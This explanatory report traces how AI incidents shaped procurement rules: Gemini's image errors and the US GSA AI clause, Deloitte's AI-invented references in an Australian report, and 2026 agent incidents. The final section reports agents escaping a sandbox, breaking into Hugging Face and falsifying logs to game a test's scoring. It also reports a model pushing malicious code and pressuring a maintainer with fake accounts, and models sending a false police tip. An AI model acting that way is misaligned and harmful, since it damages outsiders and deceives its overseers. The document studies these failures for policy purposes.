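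President Trump referred to images like Gemini's in a July 2025 order against "woke AI". By October 2026 the order had contributed to a standard clause for federal AI contracts. Most of that clause concerns other matters, and almost nothing remains of the order's principles in the latest version.

### What went wrong with the images

Google gave Gemini the ability to generate pictures of people in early February 2024. Within weeks, users were sharing historically inaccurate pictures, such as women as popes and Black men among the American founders. Gemini also refused some requests for pictures of white people. Google turned the feature off on 22 February.

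Image generators learn from pictures on the internet and reproduce the stereotypes in them, so a request for "a chief executive" may return a white man almost every time. Developers try to correct this by adjusting the model or by adding words to the user's request before the model receives it. Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice-president at Google, wrote in a blog post that the company had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but had not accounted for requests where a range was clearly wrong. The model had also become more cautious than intended and refused harmless requests.

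The failure therefore came from applying a correction to nearly all requests when it suited only some. Varying the race and sex of "a doctor" is harmless, but doing the same to "a signer of the Declaration of Independence" falsifies history. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff that the results were "completely unacceptable". Gemini resumed generating pictures of people in August 2024, at first for paying subscribers.

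The incident fits part of Birkland's definition of a focusing event, since it was sudden and officials learned of it at the same time as the public. It fits the harm requirement less well, because many people were offended but no identifiable group had lost anything that a new rule could restore or protect.

### From the images to an order

Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, on 23 July 2025. Its first example is an AI model that changed the race or sex of popes, America's founders and Vikings. The order does not name Google, but the description matches Gemini's images. The order attributes the error to training that put "diversity, equity and inclusion" (DEI) ahead of accuracy.

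The order requires agencies to buy only large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI that answers in ordinary language) that follow two "unbiased AI principles". The first requires a model to be truthful, prioritise historical accuracy, science and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty. The second requires it to be a neutral tool that does not favour "ideological dogmas". If an agency ends a contract because the supplier broke these terms and did not fix the problem in a reasonable time, the supplier must pay for removing the system.

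Officials clearly cited the incident, but the policy had other origins. In his first week back in office, six months before the order, Trump had called for AI free from ideological bias and ordered agencies to end their DEI programmes. In October 2024, eight months after the images, the Biden administration had issued its own memorandum on buying AI, which contained no comparable neutrality rule. Both administrations could have responded to the incident with such a rule, but only Trump's did. Luca and colleagues similarly found that the party in power determined which gun laws followed a mass shooting. The change of government explains the order better than the images do, though they gave Trump a memorable example.

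### From the order to purchasing requirements

An executive order binds agencies but not the companies that sell to them. In December 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-26-04, which turned this order into instructions for agency buyers. Agencies had 90 days, until 11 March 2026, to update their purchasing policies, according to Federal News Network's *OMB sets procurement guardrails for buying AI tools* (2025).

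The memorandum relies mainly on disclosure. Fox Rothschild's *New OMB Memo Imposes Detailed New Disclosure Requirement on Government Contractors* (2025) explains that suppliers must give an agency enough information to judge whether a model follows the two principles. They must provide at least a usage policy, a document describing the model and a way for users to report bad answers. With a full account of how Google tuned Gemini, its buyers might have spotted the problem, but only if someone had thought to ask how the tuning affected historical requests.

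Each agency could have written its own contract terms, but many buy through the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that the rest of the government can use. The GSA's largest catalogue of these contracts is the Multiple Award Schedule. A standard GSA clause can therefore apply to a large part of the federal market at once.

### Three versions of one clause

GSA released the first draft of clause 552.239-7001, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), on 6 March 2026, five days before the deadline in M-26-04. It published a second draft on 17 June and the version now in use in late September. *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) compares the June draft with the first, and *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) describes the September changes.

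| Term | March draft | June draft | September version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Contracts for "Artificial Intelligence capabilities", which it does not define | LLMs that process government data, except in common commercial products or where their use is incidental | Purchases in which an LLM is a material feature and handles government data, including document tools; normally not a contractor's internal use |
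| Neutrality or accuracy | "Commercial efforts" to ensure that the system follows the unbiased AI principles | A duty to ensure it, without the softer wording | "Reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity |
| Notice | 72 hours for a security incident; seven days for a change that worsens bias, safety or truthfulness | 72 hours for an incident; also notice of harmful changes | 72 hours for a material violation of the clause; seven days for harmful changes |
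| Government testing | At any time, with tests it need not disclose | Undisclosed tests, but it must explain a finding of non-compliance | Automated tests for bias, truthfulness, safety and "unsolicited ideological content" |
| Suspension | Until the supplier fixes performance problems | The same | At any time |
| Subcontractors | The main contractor answers for every AI provider it uses | Separate terms for four roles in the supply chain; "due diligence" in choosing providers | Terms for subcontractors that handle government data; "best efforts" to vet them |
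| Liability for removal costs | Reasonable costs after termination for breaking the principles, with no cap | Only after written notice and a failure to fix the problem; capped | Capped at 25 percent of the affected order |

The neutrality duty became stricter before it became weaker. The June draft dropped the words "commercial efforts", so a supplier would have had to guarantee the result (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, 2026). It also removed DEI as the named example of a dogma, according to Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026).

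The September version removed the word "historical", the closest link to Gemini. The March draft had required a system to be "truthful" and to prioritise "historical accuracy". The new text calls for reasonable efforts to build a model that responds to factual questions and prioritises "accuracy". It also drops "truthful" from this duty, though the government may still test for truthfulness.

The 72-hour notice in the March draft would not have covered pictures like Gemini's. The draft took its definition of "incident" from a federal information security law, which concerns threats to data and computer systems, and a model that generates a picture of a Black Viking has not leaked or damaged anyone's data. The seven-day notice comes closer to covering such pictures, because it requires a supplier to report a change that makes a model materially less truthful. But the supplier has to notice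 the effect before it can report the change, and Google evidently had not noticed it in Gemini.

The liability change that helped suppliers most was the cap on removal costs. If an agency cancels a $4 million order for cause, the supplier now owes at most $1 million towards removing the system. The March draft set no limit. It also gave suppliers no time to correct the fault, although Trump's order had called for a correction period.

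### What the comments changed

GSA originally planned to add the clause to its catalogue in the spring. After companies asked for more time, it extended the comment period to 3 April and postponed the change (GovWin IQ, *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh*, 2026). In the first round of comments, the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement (2026), an association of government contractors, asked GSA to exempt products in which AI plays only an incidental part, and the June draft exempted them.

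*Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that the second round drew more than 75 comments. Several requests closely match the September text. The software industry group BSA asked to limit the neutrality duty to "commercially reasonable efforts". The chipmaker Nvidia wrote that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship", and the clause now applies to subcontractors only if they handle government data. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, proposed a test for when records of AI use reveal how the government works, and a new definition uses almost the same questions.

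GSA warned in its spring notice (GSA, 2026) that it would not formally answer comments, and it does not expect to publish a line-by-line list of the September changes. The main evidence that these comments led to the changes is therefore the resemblance between them. This evidence is fairly good, because the changes are specific and nearly all of them favour the people who asked for them.

Suppliers did not get everything they asked for. BSA also wanted widely available tests in place of the government's undisclosed ones, but the government still chooses what to test for. The right to suspend a system became broader. The June draft had exempted AI built into products such as word processors, but some document tools were later covered again. The software company Palantir argued that GSA had no authority to make a government-wide rule, but it failed to get the clause withdrawn.

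Suppliers of open models won a partial exemption. Nvidia had objected that a publisher who gives a model away may have no contract with the government and no access to its data, and so could not comply with duties passed down to it. PSC (2026), another contractors' association, called such duties unworkable for developers of open-weight models, whose weights (the numbers that determine how a model responds) anyone can download and run. Main contractors no longer have to pass the terms on foreign control down to suppliers of "fully open" models, whose code and training data are public. Models released with only their weights do not qualify.

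GSA removed the list of "unbiased AI principles" and the ban on encoding "partisan or ideological judgments". The term now appears mainly in a requirement that suppliers still produce, on request, documents about testing against the principles. *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026) quotes Tillipman as saying "Hallelujah" and reports her view that GSA could go only so far because the president's order remains in force.

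Suppliers' ability to refuse GSA's terms probably helps explain these changes. Companies warned that they might sell to agencies through other contracts if the terms were too onerous. People arrested after false facial recognition matches had no similar choice. Coffee describes industry weakening financial rules in the years after legislators pass them, whereas the neutrality duty shrank in the six months before it applied to anyone.

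### A rule without formal rulemaking

GSA has a regulation that governs its contracts. To amend it permanently, the agency would normally publish a proposal, consider public comments and issue a final rule that responds to the important ones. It issued the AI clause as a "class deviation" instead. This is a decision to depart from the regulation for a whole category of contracts, and it works faster:

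1. GSA signs a memorandum containing the new text.
2. Its contracting officers may use the text immediately, and must use it by a stated date. For the AI clause that date was 19 October 2026.
3. The text stays in effect until GSA rescinds it or writes it into the regulation, as GSA (2026) set out in an earlier version of the memorandum.

Officers may also add the clause to existing contracts at their discretion. GSA planned to add it to the Multiple Award Schedule on 6 November and begin formal rulemaking later, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. GSA has given no date for the rulemaking.

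A class deviation binds suppliers who sign as firmly as any other contract term, but it is less secure as policy because GSA can withdraw it without a vote in Congress or another round of comments. Sam Finnerty, a lawyer quoted in GovWin IQ's *Is the FAR Overhaul Creating Contractor Compliance Traps?*, calls the wider use of deviations in federal purchasing "adopt first, finalize later" and fears that it will make later rulemaking a formality.

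That criticism is weaker for this clause, because GSA held two rounds of comments and a public hearing beforehand and changed the text substantially. GSA had also said in its June notice, *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), that a deviation might come next. But GSA did not have to explain why it rejected comments, so the public knows little about why the government kept a test for "unsolicited ideological content" while dropping the principle behind it.

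### Other causes of the clause

Most of the March draft dealt with data and foreign AI, not political bias. It gave the government ownership of everything its staff typed into a system and everything the system produced. It banned suppliers from training their models on that data, required them to let agencies move the data to a competitor, and prohibited foreign AI.

These duties follow an earlier White House memorandum, M-25-22 of April 2025, which directed agencies buying AI to protect government data, avoid dependence on a single supplier and favour American products. The March draft cites it for the definition of "American AI Systems", a connection that Ward & Berry's *Navigating the GSA’s Proposed AI Procurement Clause* also makes. Since M-25-22 came out three months before the order on woke AI, GSA would probably have written some kind of AI clause even without the Gemini incident.

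A dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, seems to have shaped another part of the clause. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic refused to drop its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. In late February 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. GSA released its draft about a week later, and Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) discussed it in the context of these events.

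The wording of the March draft supports the connection. It gave the government an irrevocable licence to use a system for "any lawful Government purpose" during the contract, and it stated that the system "must not refuse" to produce results because of the supplier's "discretionary policies". A company could hardly have kept restrictions like Anthropic's under those terms. The order on woke AI also included a refusal among its examples, in which a system would not produce pictures celebrating white people's achievements, but the licence is much closer to what the Pentagon had demanded than to that example.

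The timing is less conclusive. The March draft is dated February 2026 in its heading, and Alston & Bird date the version before June's to January. Other lawyers, including Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, date that version to March. The January date may come from GSA's rewrite of the same part of its regulation, which it signed that month. If a draft existed in January, the president's ban on Anthropic cannot have prompted it, though the Pentagon's demands might have influenced it. The 11 March deadline in M-26-04 is enough to explain why GSA published when it did. The dispute therefore probably accounts for only a few important sentences in the clause.

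Those sentences did not last. The June draft limited the government's licence to what each contract needs. Meanwhile, the Pentagon excluded Anthropic under a separate law on supply-chain security, and a federal appeals court upheld the decision, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech*. GSA kept dealing with the company, and in September it extended until 31 October an offer of Claude to agencies for $1 per user (Will, 2026, *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month*).

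### Did the images show a serious failure?

Supporters of the order see the pictures as a visible case of a fault that usually stays hidden. Anyone can see that a Black soldier in a 1943 German uniform is wrong, but an official might never notice if a developer's instructions slanted a summary of public comments or a briefing on a disputed policy. In their view, the harm from the pictures themselves matters little, because the pictures showed that a large company could release a product whose adjustments overrode the facts. Google withdrew the feature for six months, which suggests that it also took the fault seriously.

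Critics can answer that the pictures fooled hardly anyone, that Google withdrew them within weeks, and that the feature had been back for almost a year when Trump signed the order. No federal agency is known to have relied on one of the pictures. Critics also doubt that the remedy can work. Tillipman calls the requirement to buy only "unbiased" models unworkable "both technically and contractually". The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, a contractors' group, argued in its August *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that companies that only resell or integrate someone else's model cannot guarantee its neutrality.

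An essay in Lawfare goes further and argues that language models have no mechanism for determining whether a statement is true. That objection to an accuracy duty is too strong, because developers can measure how often a model answers factual questions correctly, and a model can look up sources before it replies. Neutrality is much harder to measure, because people disagree about which answers are neutral. Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, accepts that the government should test models for bias but told Will that she does not know what "unsolicited ideological content" means.

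Much of the disagreement is about whether Google had the wrong aim or carried out a reasonable aim badly. The order is based on the view that the aim was wrong, which leads to a rule against ideological goals. Raghavan's explanation implies that the execution was bad, which calls for better testing. Both could be true, since Google did intend to show a range of people, but the evidence for poor testing is stronger. Poor testing can explain why the company released inaccurate pictures of popes without assuming that it wanted them. A broad neutrality rule could also discourage useful corrections. A supplier that stops its model from drawing every chief executive as a white man might worry that an official will call the change ideological.

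The September version is closer to a testing rule. It calls for reasonable efforts on accuracy, lets the government run its own tests and requires notice when a change makes a model worse. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, told Will that it leaves "less opportunity for political weaponization", though an administration could still read it broadly. The right to suspend a system at any time adds to that risk, because an official does not have to show that the system gave a false answer.

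It is less certain how well the clause would handle another failure like Gemini's. The clause applies to chatbots and other products built around an LLM, so it probably covers a chatbot that draws pictures but may not cover a stand-alone image generator. A supplier could also argue that a request for a picture is not a request for "factual information or analysis". The government's tests would catch the fault only if they included historical pictures.

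Several of the other duties might prevent more serious harm than Gemini's images caused, and they didn't need those images as a justification. Limits on who may see government data protect citizens whose records an agency feeds into a model. The restrictions on foreign control address the risk that someone could secretly alter a model's answers. The March draft also required systems to summarize the steps between a question and its answer and to let people intervene, which would help an agency investigate many kinds of error.

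### Case record

Almost three years after the images appeared, the order and the clause are both binding. The two measures do not yet amount to a lasting change, because no agency appears to have enforced the accuracy or neutrality terms against a supplier. The removal of Anthropic did not enforce those terms, since it concerned restrictions on use and relied on other powers.

| Case record | Gemini images, measured from February 2024 |
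|---|---|
| First official response | About 17 months to a formal federal one: the executive order of July 2025 |
| First binding rule | The same order, which binds agencies. GSA's clause for suppliers became mandatory after two years and eight months, in October 2026 |
| In force in December 2026 | The order, memoranda M-25-22 and M-26-04, and the September version of the clause, which GSA can rescind |
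| Evidence of enforcement | None known for the accuracy or neutrality terms |
| Does the rule address the cause? | Slightly: testing and notice of harmful changes could expose a similar fault, but the accuracy duty is soft, and Google had corrected the original problem before the order |

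## Fabricated references in a report the Australian government bought

The US federal clause does not normally cover AI that a contractor uses for its own work. In Australia, the consultancy Deloitte used AI in this way on a report that it sold to the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations for about A$440,000, and the AI introduced invented references. The errors became public in August 2025, and Deloitte repaid less than a quarter of the price. By December, the government's standard orders for consultants included terms on AI.

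The report reviewed the Targeted Compliance Framework, the rules and software that can suspend a jobseeker's payments over a missed appointment or other obligation. The department wanted an independent opinion on whether the software worked as intended, a sensitive question after Robodebt.

### How the references went wrong

Deloitte dated its final report 4 July 2025. Christopher Rudge, a University of Sydney academic who studies health and welfare law, noticed that it cited works that did not seem to exist. On 22 August, a journalist sent a list of examples to the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025), which later released emails containing the list. Deloitte had attributed two books to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, who confirmed that neither existed. She had written blog posts with similar titles and a real book on the rule of law.

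Another false reference was harder to spot. Terry Carney, the former tribunal member who had ruled against Robodebt debts, did publish an article in the journal issue that Deloitte cited, but under a different title. Deloitte used the reference to support advice on designing software in separate modules. According to the journalist, the article argues against placing excessive conditions on welfare. The source therefore did not support the advice, so the error went beyond the title.

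Deloitte explained the errors in a letter of 2 September, which the Department of Finance (2025) released. At the end of the project, Deloitte's staff had given AI tools a list of sources and some draft citations, and told the tools to complete the citations in a set style. They had also asked for a shorter summary of Deanna Amato's court case, which ended Robodebt's income averaging. A language model that lacks the details of a source will often invent plausible ones. Paoli (2025) reported in Fortune that the original report also contained an invented quotation from a federal court judgment.

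According to the letter, staff had reviewed the output and corrected some errors but missed others. In October, Deloitte's chief executive admitted in a written apology that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed" (Deloitte (2025)). The failure was therefore that staff checked the work badly or not at all. The AI tools introduced the errors, but staff would have caught them by comparing all output with the original sources, as Deloitte had trained them to do.

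### What Deloitte disclosed and repaid

The employment department had approved the use of AI only to help analyse computer code, with a tool based on ChatGPT that ran on the department's own cloud account. Nobody had asked it to approve the use of AI on the citations. Deloitte told the finance department that it had informed the employment department of the "nature and cause" of the errors. The employment department disputed this, saying that Deloitte's staff had apologised for badly transcribed references but had never mentioned AI, and it asked the firm to correct the statement.

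Deloitte delivered a corrected report on 26 September. The firm had fixed the citations, rewritten the summary of the Amato case and added a note about AI to the methodology. According to the firm, the note covered the approved code-analysis tool, which had not caused the false references. Readers could therefore learn that Deloitte had used AI, but not how the errors got in.

Deloitte refunded A$97,587, the last instalment of the price. The department argued that this payment depended on a report of professional quality, and that Deloitte had admitted breaking its own policy on telling clients about AI. The department cited no contract term on AI, which suggests that the contract had no useful one. It got the refund because it had tied a payment to the quality of the final report.

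Barbara Pocock, a Greens senator, questioned officials about the refund, which her party called "measly" in *Greens slam Deloitte's unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025). The department had paid for independent assurance, but Deloitte's own chief risk officer directed the review that cleared the findings. That weakens any argument by Deloitte that the department received most of what it paid for because the errors did not affect the findings. The finance department later asked how independent the reviewers were of the original project team.

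### What changed after the errors

The finance department, which oversees federal purchasing, learned of the errors from the press and spoke to Deloitte within three days. In October 2025, it wrote to every federal agency that had hired Deloitte in the past year to ask about the quality of the firm's work. Officials told senators in December that the department was reviewing Deloitte's listing as an approved supplier, according to Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025).

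Suitable contract terms existed before the incident. The Digital Transformation Agency (DTA), which advises the government on technology, published a second version of its model AI clauses on 17 March 2025 (Hogan Lovells, *Australia's Model Clauses provide framework for AI procurement*). The government's own lawyers said these could cover a consultant who used AI to prepare a report (AGS, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) model clauses*, 2025). The clauses dealt with approval, output checks, records and banned systems, but agencies did not have to use them (Dawson, Clarke and colleagues, *New model clauses for AI and what they mean for procurement*, 2025). Deloitte signed its order in December 2024, before this version came out, but the parties could have added the clauses when they amended the order in June 2025.

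Another term, already compulsory, requires federal suppliers to report matters that could harm the government's reputation, according to a briefing from the Department of Finance. This duty is weak if the supplier can decide that there is nothing to report. Deloitte's agreement required it to report a "significant event", but the firm told the finance department that it did not think the errors had, or could have, the serious effects that the term described. Six days later, the employment department wrote that the errors created "reputational risk" for both of them.

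After the incident, the finance department added AI terms to its templates for two panels, which are lists of pre-approved suppliers. One was the Management Advisory Services Panel, through which the employment department had hired Deloitte. The terms were in that panel's order template, *Schedule 6* (Department of Finance, 2025), by December 2025. An email from the finance department announcing the change does not mention Deloitte. The main duties in the terms closely resemble those in the DTA's clauses. The incident probably explains why the finance department added these terms to standard consultancy orders when it did, but the idea predates the incident.

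The new terms are close to mandatory. Federal departments and many other agencies must buy consultancy services through the panel, with a limited allowance for using other suppliers. The template says that agencies "must" choose one of two options on AI. It also says that using the template is optional, but the Department of Finance's *Management Advisory Services Panel for the Whole of Australia Government User Guide* (2026) says that agencies should use it.

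### How the clauses work

An agency first decides whether a consultant may use AI at all. If it agrees, the consultant must describe in its quote which systems it will use, for what purpose and how extensively, what government data they will handle, and how people will supervise them. The agency copies the parts it approves into the order, which then sets these duties:

- **Approved use.** The consultant may use AI only as the order describes.
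- **Responsibility.** It answers for the whole job, including any AI that its subcontractors use.
- **Checking.** It must check AI output to ensure that it is "accurate and reliable".
- **Records.** It must keep detailed records of which systems it used and how, and provide them promptly on request.
- **Banned systems.** It must keep products from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and any others that the agency lists, out of the work. If it discovers one, it must tell the agency immediately and stop using it.

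If these terms had applied to Deloitte, using AI to complete the citations would have breached them unless the order listed that use. The false references would have been strong evidence of another breach, because the checks had not ensured accuracy. The agency could also have demanded records of what the staff had asked the tools to do.

The remedies fit the incident less well. The AI terms expressly allow an agency to end the contract immediately if the consultant uses a banned system or fails to report it. They give no similar right for invented references, so the agency would have to rely on the contract's general terms or withhold a payment, much as the employment department did. The strongest remedy therefore protects government data, which was not the problem in Deloitte's report.

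If the agency refuses consent, the consultant may not use any AI system. The template defines this as a system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs", wording also used in the definition by the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries. Read literally, this could cover an ordinary search engine or a modern spelling checker, so even a careful consultant might break the ban by accident. The law firm Mallesons urged agencies to think about how the DTA's clauses would work in practice before copying them into contracts. The finance department's guide also warns that excluding AI could make a project slower and more expensive.

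### European and British terms

The EU's model contractual clauses for AI come from a network of public buyers that the European Commission supports. The March 2025 edition has a full version for high-risk AI systems and a lighter one for others. When a public body attaches them to a contract for an AI system, the supplier must manage the system's risks, document how it works and allow human oversight. The clauses draw on the AI Act and on terms that the city of Amsterdam began drafting in 2018. They would not have helped with Deloitte's report, because the firm was selling advice, not an AI system.

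Britain's procurement policy note on AI transparency, PPN 017, is closer to the Australian terms. It replaced a note from March 2024 and applies to central government bodies. It suggests optional questions about whether a supplier used AI to write its bid and whether it will use AI to deliver the service. The older *Guidelines for AI procurement* are also advisory and deal mainly with buying AI systems.

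| Terms | Are they binding? | Do they cover a consultant's use of AI? | Did an incident prompt them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DTA model clauses, March 2025 version | Only if an agency puts them in a contract | Yes | No, they predate the Deloitte case |
| Australian consultancy panel terms, in use by December 2025 | Yes, once in a signed order; agencies are told to include them | Yes | Probably, at least in their timing |
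| EU model clauses, March 2025 version | Only if a buyer puts them in a contract | No, they are for buying AI systems | No single incident is known |
| UK PPN 017, February 2025 | The note applies to central government, but its questions are optional | Yes, through questions to bidders | No single incident is known; it responded to growing use of AI |

PPN 017 came out about six months before the Deloitte errors became public, and the note it replaced was almost a year older. This is more evidence that governments were moving towards disclosure anyway. Australia's panel terms go further by requiring output checks and records.

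### Are the clauses used and enforced?

It is unclear how many contracts contain AI clauses. Australia's public contract register lists the supplier and price but does not normally show which AI option an agency chose. Judging by the panel's rules, most new federal consultancy orders should now include the terms, but agencies may leave them out, and orders signed earlier may not have them.

Enforcement is also hard to see from outside, because an agency can settle a dispute by withholding money or accepting a corrected report. The Deloitte refund came before the new terms, so it doesn't show them being enforced. In a DTA consultation on software and cloud contracts, even buyers and sellers asked for practical guidance on how AI obligations are applied and enforced, according to techpartner.news' *DMP2's Software and Cloud module updated to combat ambiguity, unclear guidance*. The DTA responded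 by strengthening the AI clauses in those contracts. The government's AI plan for the public service also promises more contract clauses, according to the law firm Maddocks.

### Similar errors elsewhere

In November 2025, Fortune reported that another Deloitte report, a study of health staffing for the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador, had cited several fake papers under the names of real researchers (Paoli, 2025, *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report*). The study cost about C$1.6 million. In August 2026, a watchdog said it could not investigate the firm's use of AI, and internal emails showed that Deloitte had helped write the government's response to press questions, according to Brake (2026), in *Watchdog says it can't investigate Deloitte over use of AI*.

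Western Australia had a similar dispute in October 2026. Deloitte had charged the state A$166,000 for a study of whether to merge three universities. Times Higher Education's *Merger cost-benefit analysis slated as 'nonsense'* (2026) reported critics' claims that errors in the study's references bore "the hallmarks of AI". *WA seeks Deloitte refund over flawed AI-aided report* (Stanciuc, 2026) traces the criticism to a Reddit post. Deloitte first called the errors minor, and the government told it to correct the study. The Guardian then found mistakes in the appendix, including a total of A$399 million for two costs that added up to A$659 million. The state asked for its money back.

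The federal terms did not apply to this contract, because Western Australia buys its own services. The study is also dated 2025, so Deloitte may have written much of it before the federal government changed its templates. The dispute is therefore not evidence that the new terms have failed, but it does show that the publicity around the first report did not lead Deloitte to find and correct the errors in this one before the public found them. Stanciuc adds that two rivals, KPMG and PwC, had similar problems with AI-written reports in 2026.

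AI's role is less certain in a $435,000 Deloitte report on the city council's staffing in Wellington, New Zealand. The mayor alleged in September 2026 that AI had written "large chunks" of the report, which counted some staff twice. Cross (2026), in *Wellington Council's $435K Deloitte Report Had AI Writing*, reports that the firm had not offered a refund. People also make this kind of mistake without AI, so the double counting alone does not prove the mayor's claim.

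### Does disclosure address unchecked work?

The Western Australian study is a useful test of disclosure, because Deloitte did state in the study that it had used AI to help gather research, summarise information and proofread. The study still cited sources that did not exist, and members of the public found these references after the government had published it. Disclosing the use of AI does not verify references, though it could have prompted officials to check them.

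Disclosure also lets an agency keep sensitive data out of an AI tool or ask for more checks before it signs, and it makes failures easier to investigate. But as more consultants use AI, a general statement that they used it becomes less useful, because it will appear in almost every report and readers still will not know which pages to doubt.

The duty to check output addresses the cause much more directly. But it leaves the checking to the consultant, and Deloitte already had an internal rule that staff should review AI output against the sources. The contract turns that kind of rule into a promise to the customer, which gives the firm more reason to follow it, but it doesn't give the customer a way to tell on delivery whether the firm has done so.

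A customer could check for false references with little effort by looking up some of them. If one in ten were false, a random sample of 20 would include at least one false reference about 88 percent of the time, or about half the time if only one in 30 were false. Officials would need to open each source and compare it with the claim it is cited for, since the reference to Carney's article named a real author and a real journal issue. They would have to check the arithmetic separately. The agency could require the consultant to supply a copy of every source and name the person who had read it, which would work equally well for errors people make without AI.

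Such checks are more effective when the agency has not yet paid in full. The finance department's guide recommends linking payments to stages of the work, which gives an agency some leverage if the final report is poor. The employment department had done this, but it accepted Deloitte's report and paid the last instalment before anyone looked up the references.

### Case record

The new terms cannot count as a lasting change before August 2027, two years after the errors became public. The panel that uses them runs until 30 September 2027 unless the finance department extends it.

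| Case record | Deloitte report, measured from August 2025, when the errors became public |
|---|---|
| First official response | The same day: the employment department asked Deloitte for an urgent explanation |
| First binding rule | Within about four months: AI terms in the standard consultancy order by December 2025, binding on suppliers that sign it |
| In force in December 2026 | The panel terms, the optional DTA clauses and the older duty to report significant events |
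| Evidence of enforcement | A refund of A$97,587 under ordinary payment terms; enforcement of the new AI terms is unclear |
| Does the rule address the cause? | Partly: it requires consultants to check AI output, but does not require agencies to verify that they have |

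## AI agents that acted outside their tests in 2026

In 2026, AI companies disclosed that AI agents had done things nobody had asked them to do. This was a different kind of failure from the Deloitte case, in which AI tools did a job badly after staff assigned it to them. An agent is software that uses an AI model and other tools to carry out a task with little human direction. In July, OpenAI's agents left a closed test and broke into another company's computers. In October, Anthropic disclosed that its models had applied for US visas and sent the police a false tip about a murder.

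Two laws requiring AI companies to report serious incidents were already in force in July, but one did not cover the break-in and the other may not have. Officials responded within weeks, but by December 2026 they had produced mostly demands, proposals and a lawsuit.

### The incidents

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, in an environment that was supposed to be isolated from the internet. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from carrying out cyberattacks, so that the result would be accurate. The agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and data. About 700 agents took part over about two and a half days, according to the legal complaint described in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity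 failures* (2026). They gained access to five customer datasets. Hugging Face stopped the attack itself, days before OpenAI traced it to its test.

Hugging Face believed that the agents were trying to get the answers to the test. METR, an independent evaluator that OpenAI allowed to investigate, concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that they mainly seemed to be trying to learn how OpenAI scored the test. In both accounts, the agents harmed an outsider while trying to get a good result.

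The public knows more about the agents' actions than about OpenAI's. The investigators agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked or how it had dealt with the problem, according to Mission Local. Their investigation also covered only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May.

Also in July, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests AI models. The model had internet access, and its cyber safeguards were off. It also created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) describes how the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person. This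 did not make the model attack less often, which weakens the explanation that it had mistaken the target for part of the test.

Anthropic made its own disclosure on 8 and 9 October. One of its test models had submitted one visa application in May and 19 in August through the public form on the State Department's website. A department official said that nobody had processed the applications and that no system had been hacked. Police in Philadelphia separately reported a false homicide tip from an Anthropic model. The company had discovered the incidents only in late September, about four months after the first application.

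### What companies already had to report

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Most of its requirements cover companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Companies report incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the public receives only an annual summary.

Jonathan Snow, an official in that office, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* describes the four categories of incident, which show why it did not.

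| Reportable event under SB 53 | What else must be true | The Hugging Face break-in |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of a model's weights | It causes death or injury | No sign of theft or injury |
| Loss of control of a model | It causes death or injury | OpenAI lost control, but nobody was hurt |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | At least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | Far below |
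| A model deceives its developer to get around controls | It materially raises the risk of catastrophe, outside a test designed to provoke the deception | Agents falsified parts of their activity logs, but the effect on risk is a matter of judgement |

KQED treats the exception for tests as a reason why the law did not apply, which is debatable because OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, not deception. Even without the exception, the fourth category would have depended on a judgement about catastrophic risk, which the company is the first to make. The other categories apply only after serious harm, whereas the federal crash-reporting order covers even minor crashes, such as a robotaxi scraping a pole.

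The state would have learned little from a report anyway, because a company has to give only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, whether it involved internal use of a model, and a short description. The penalty for a violation is at most $1 million. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

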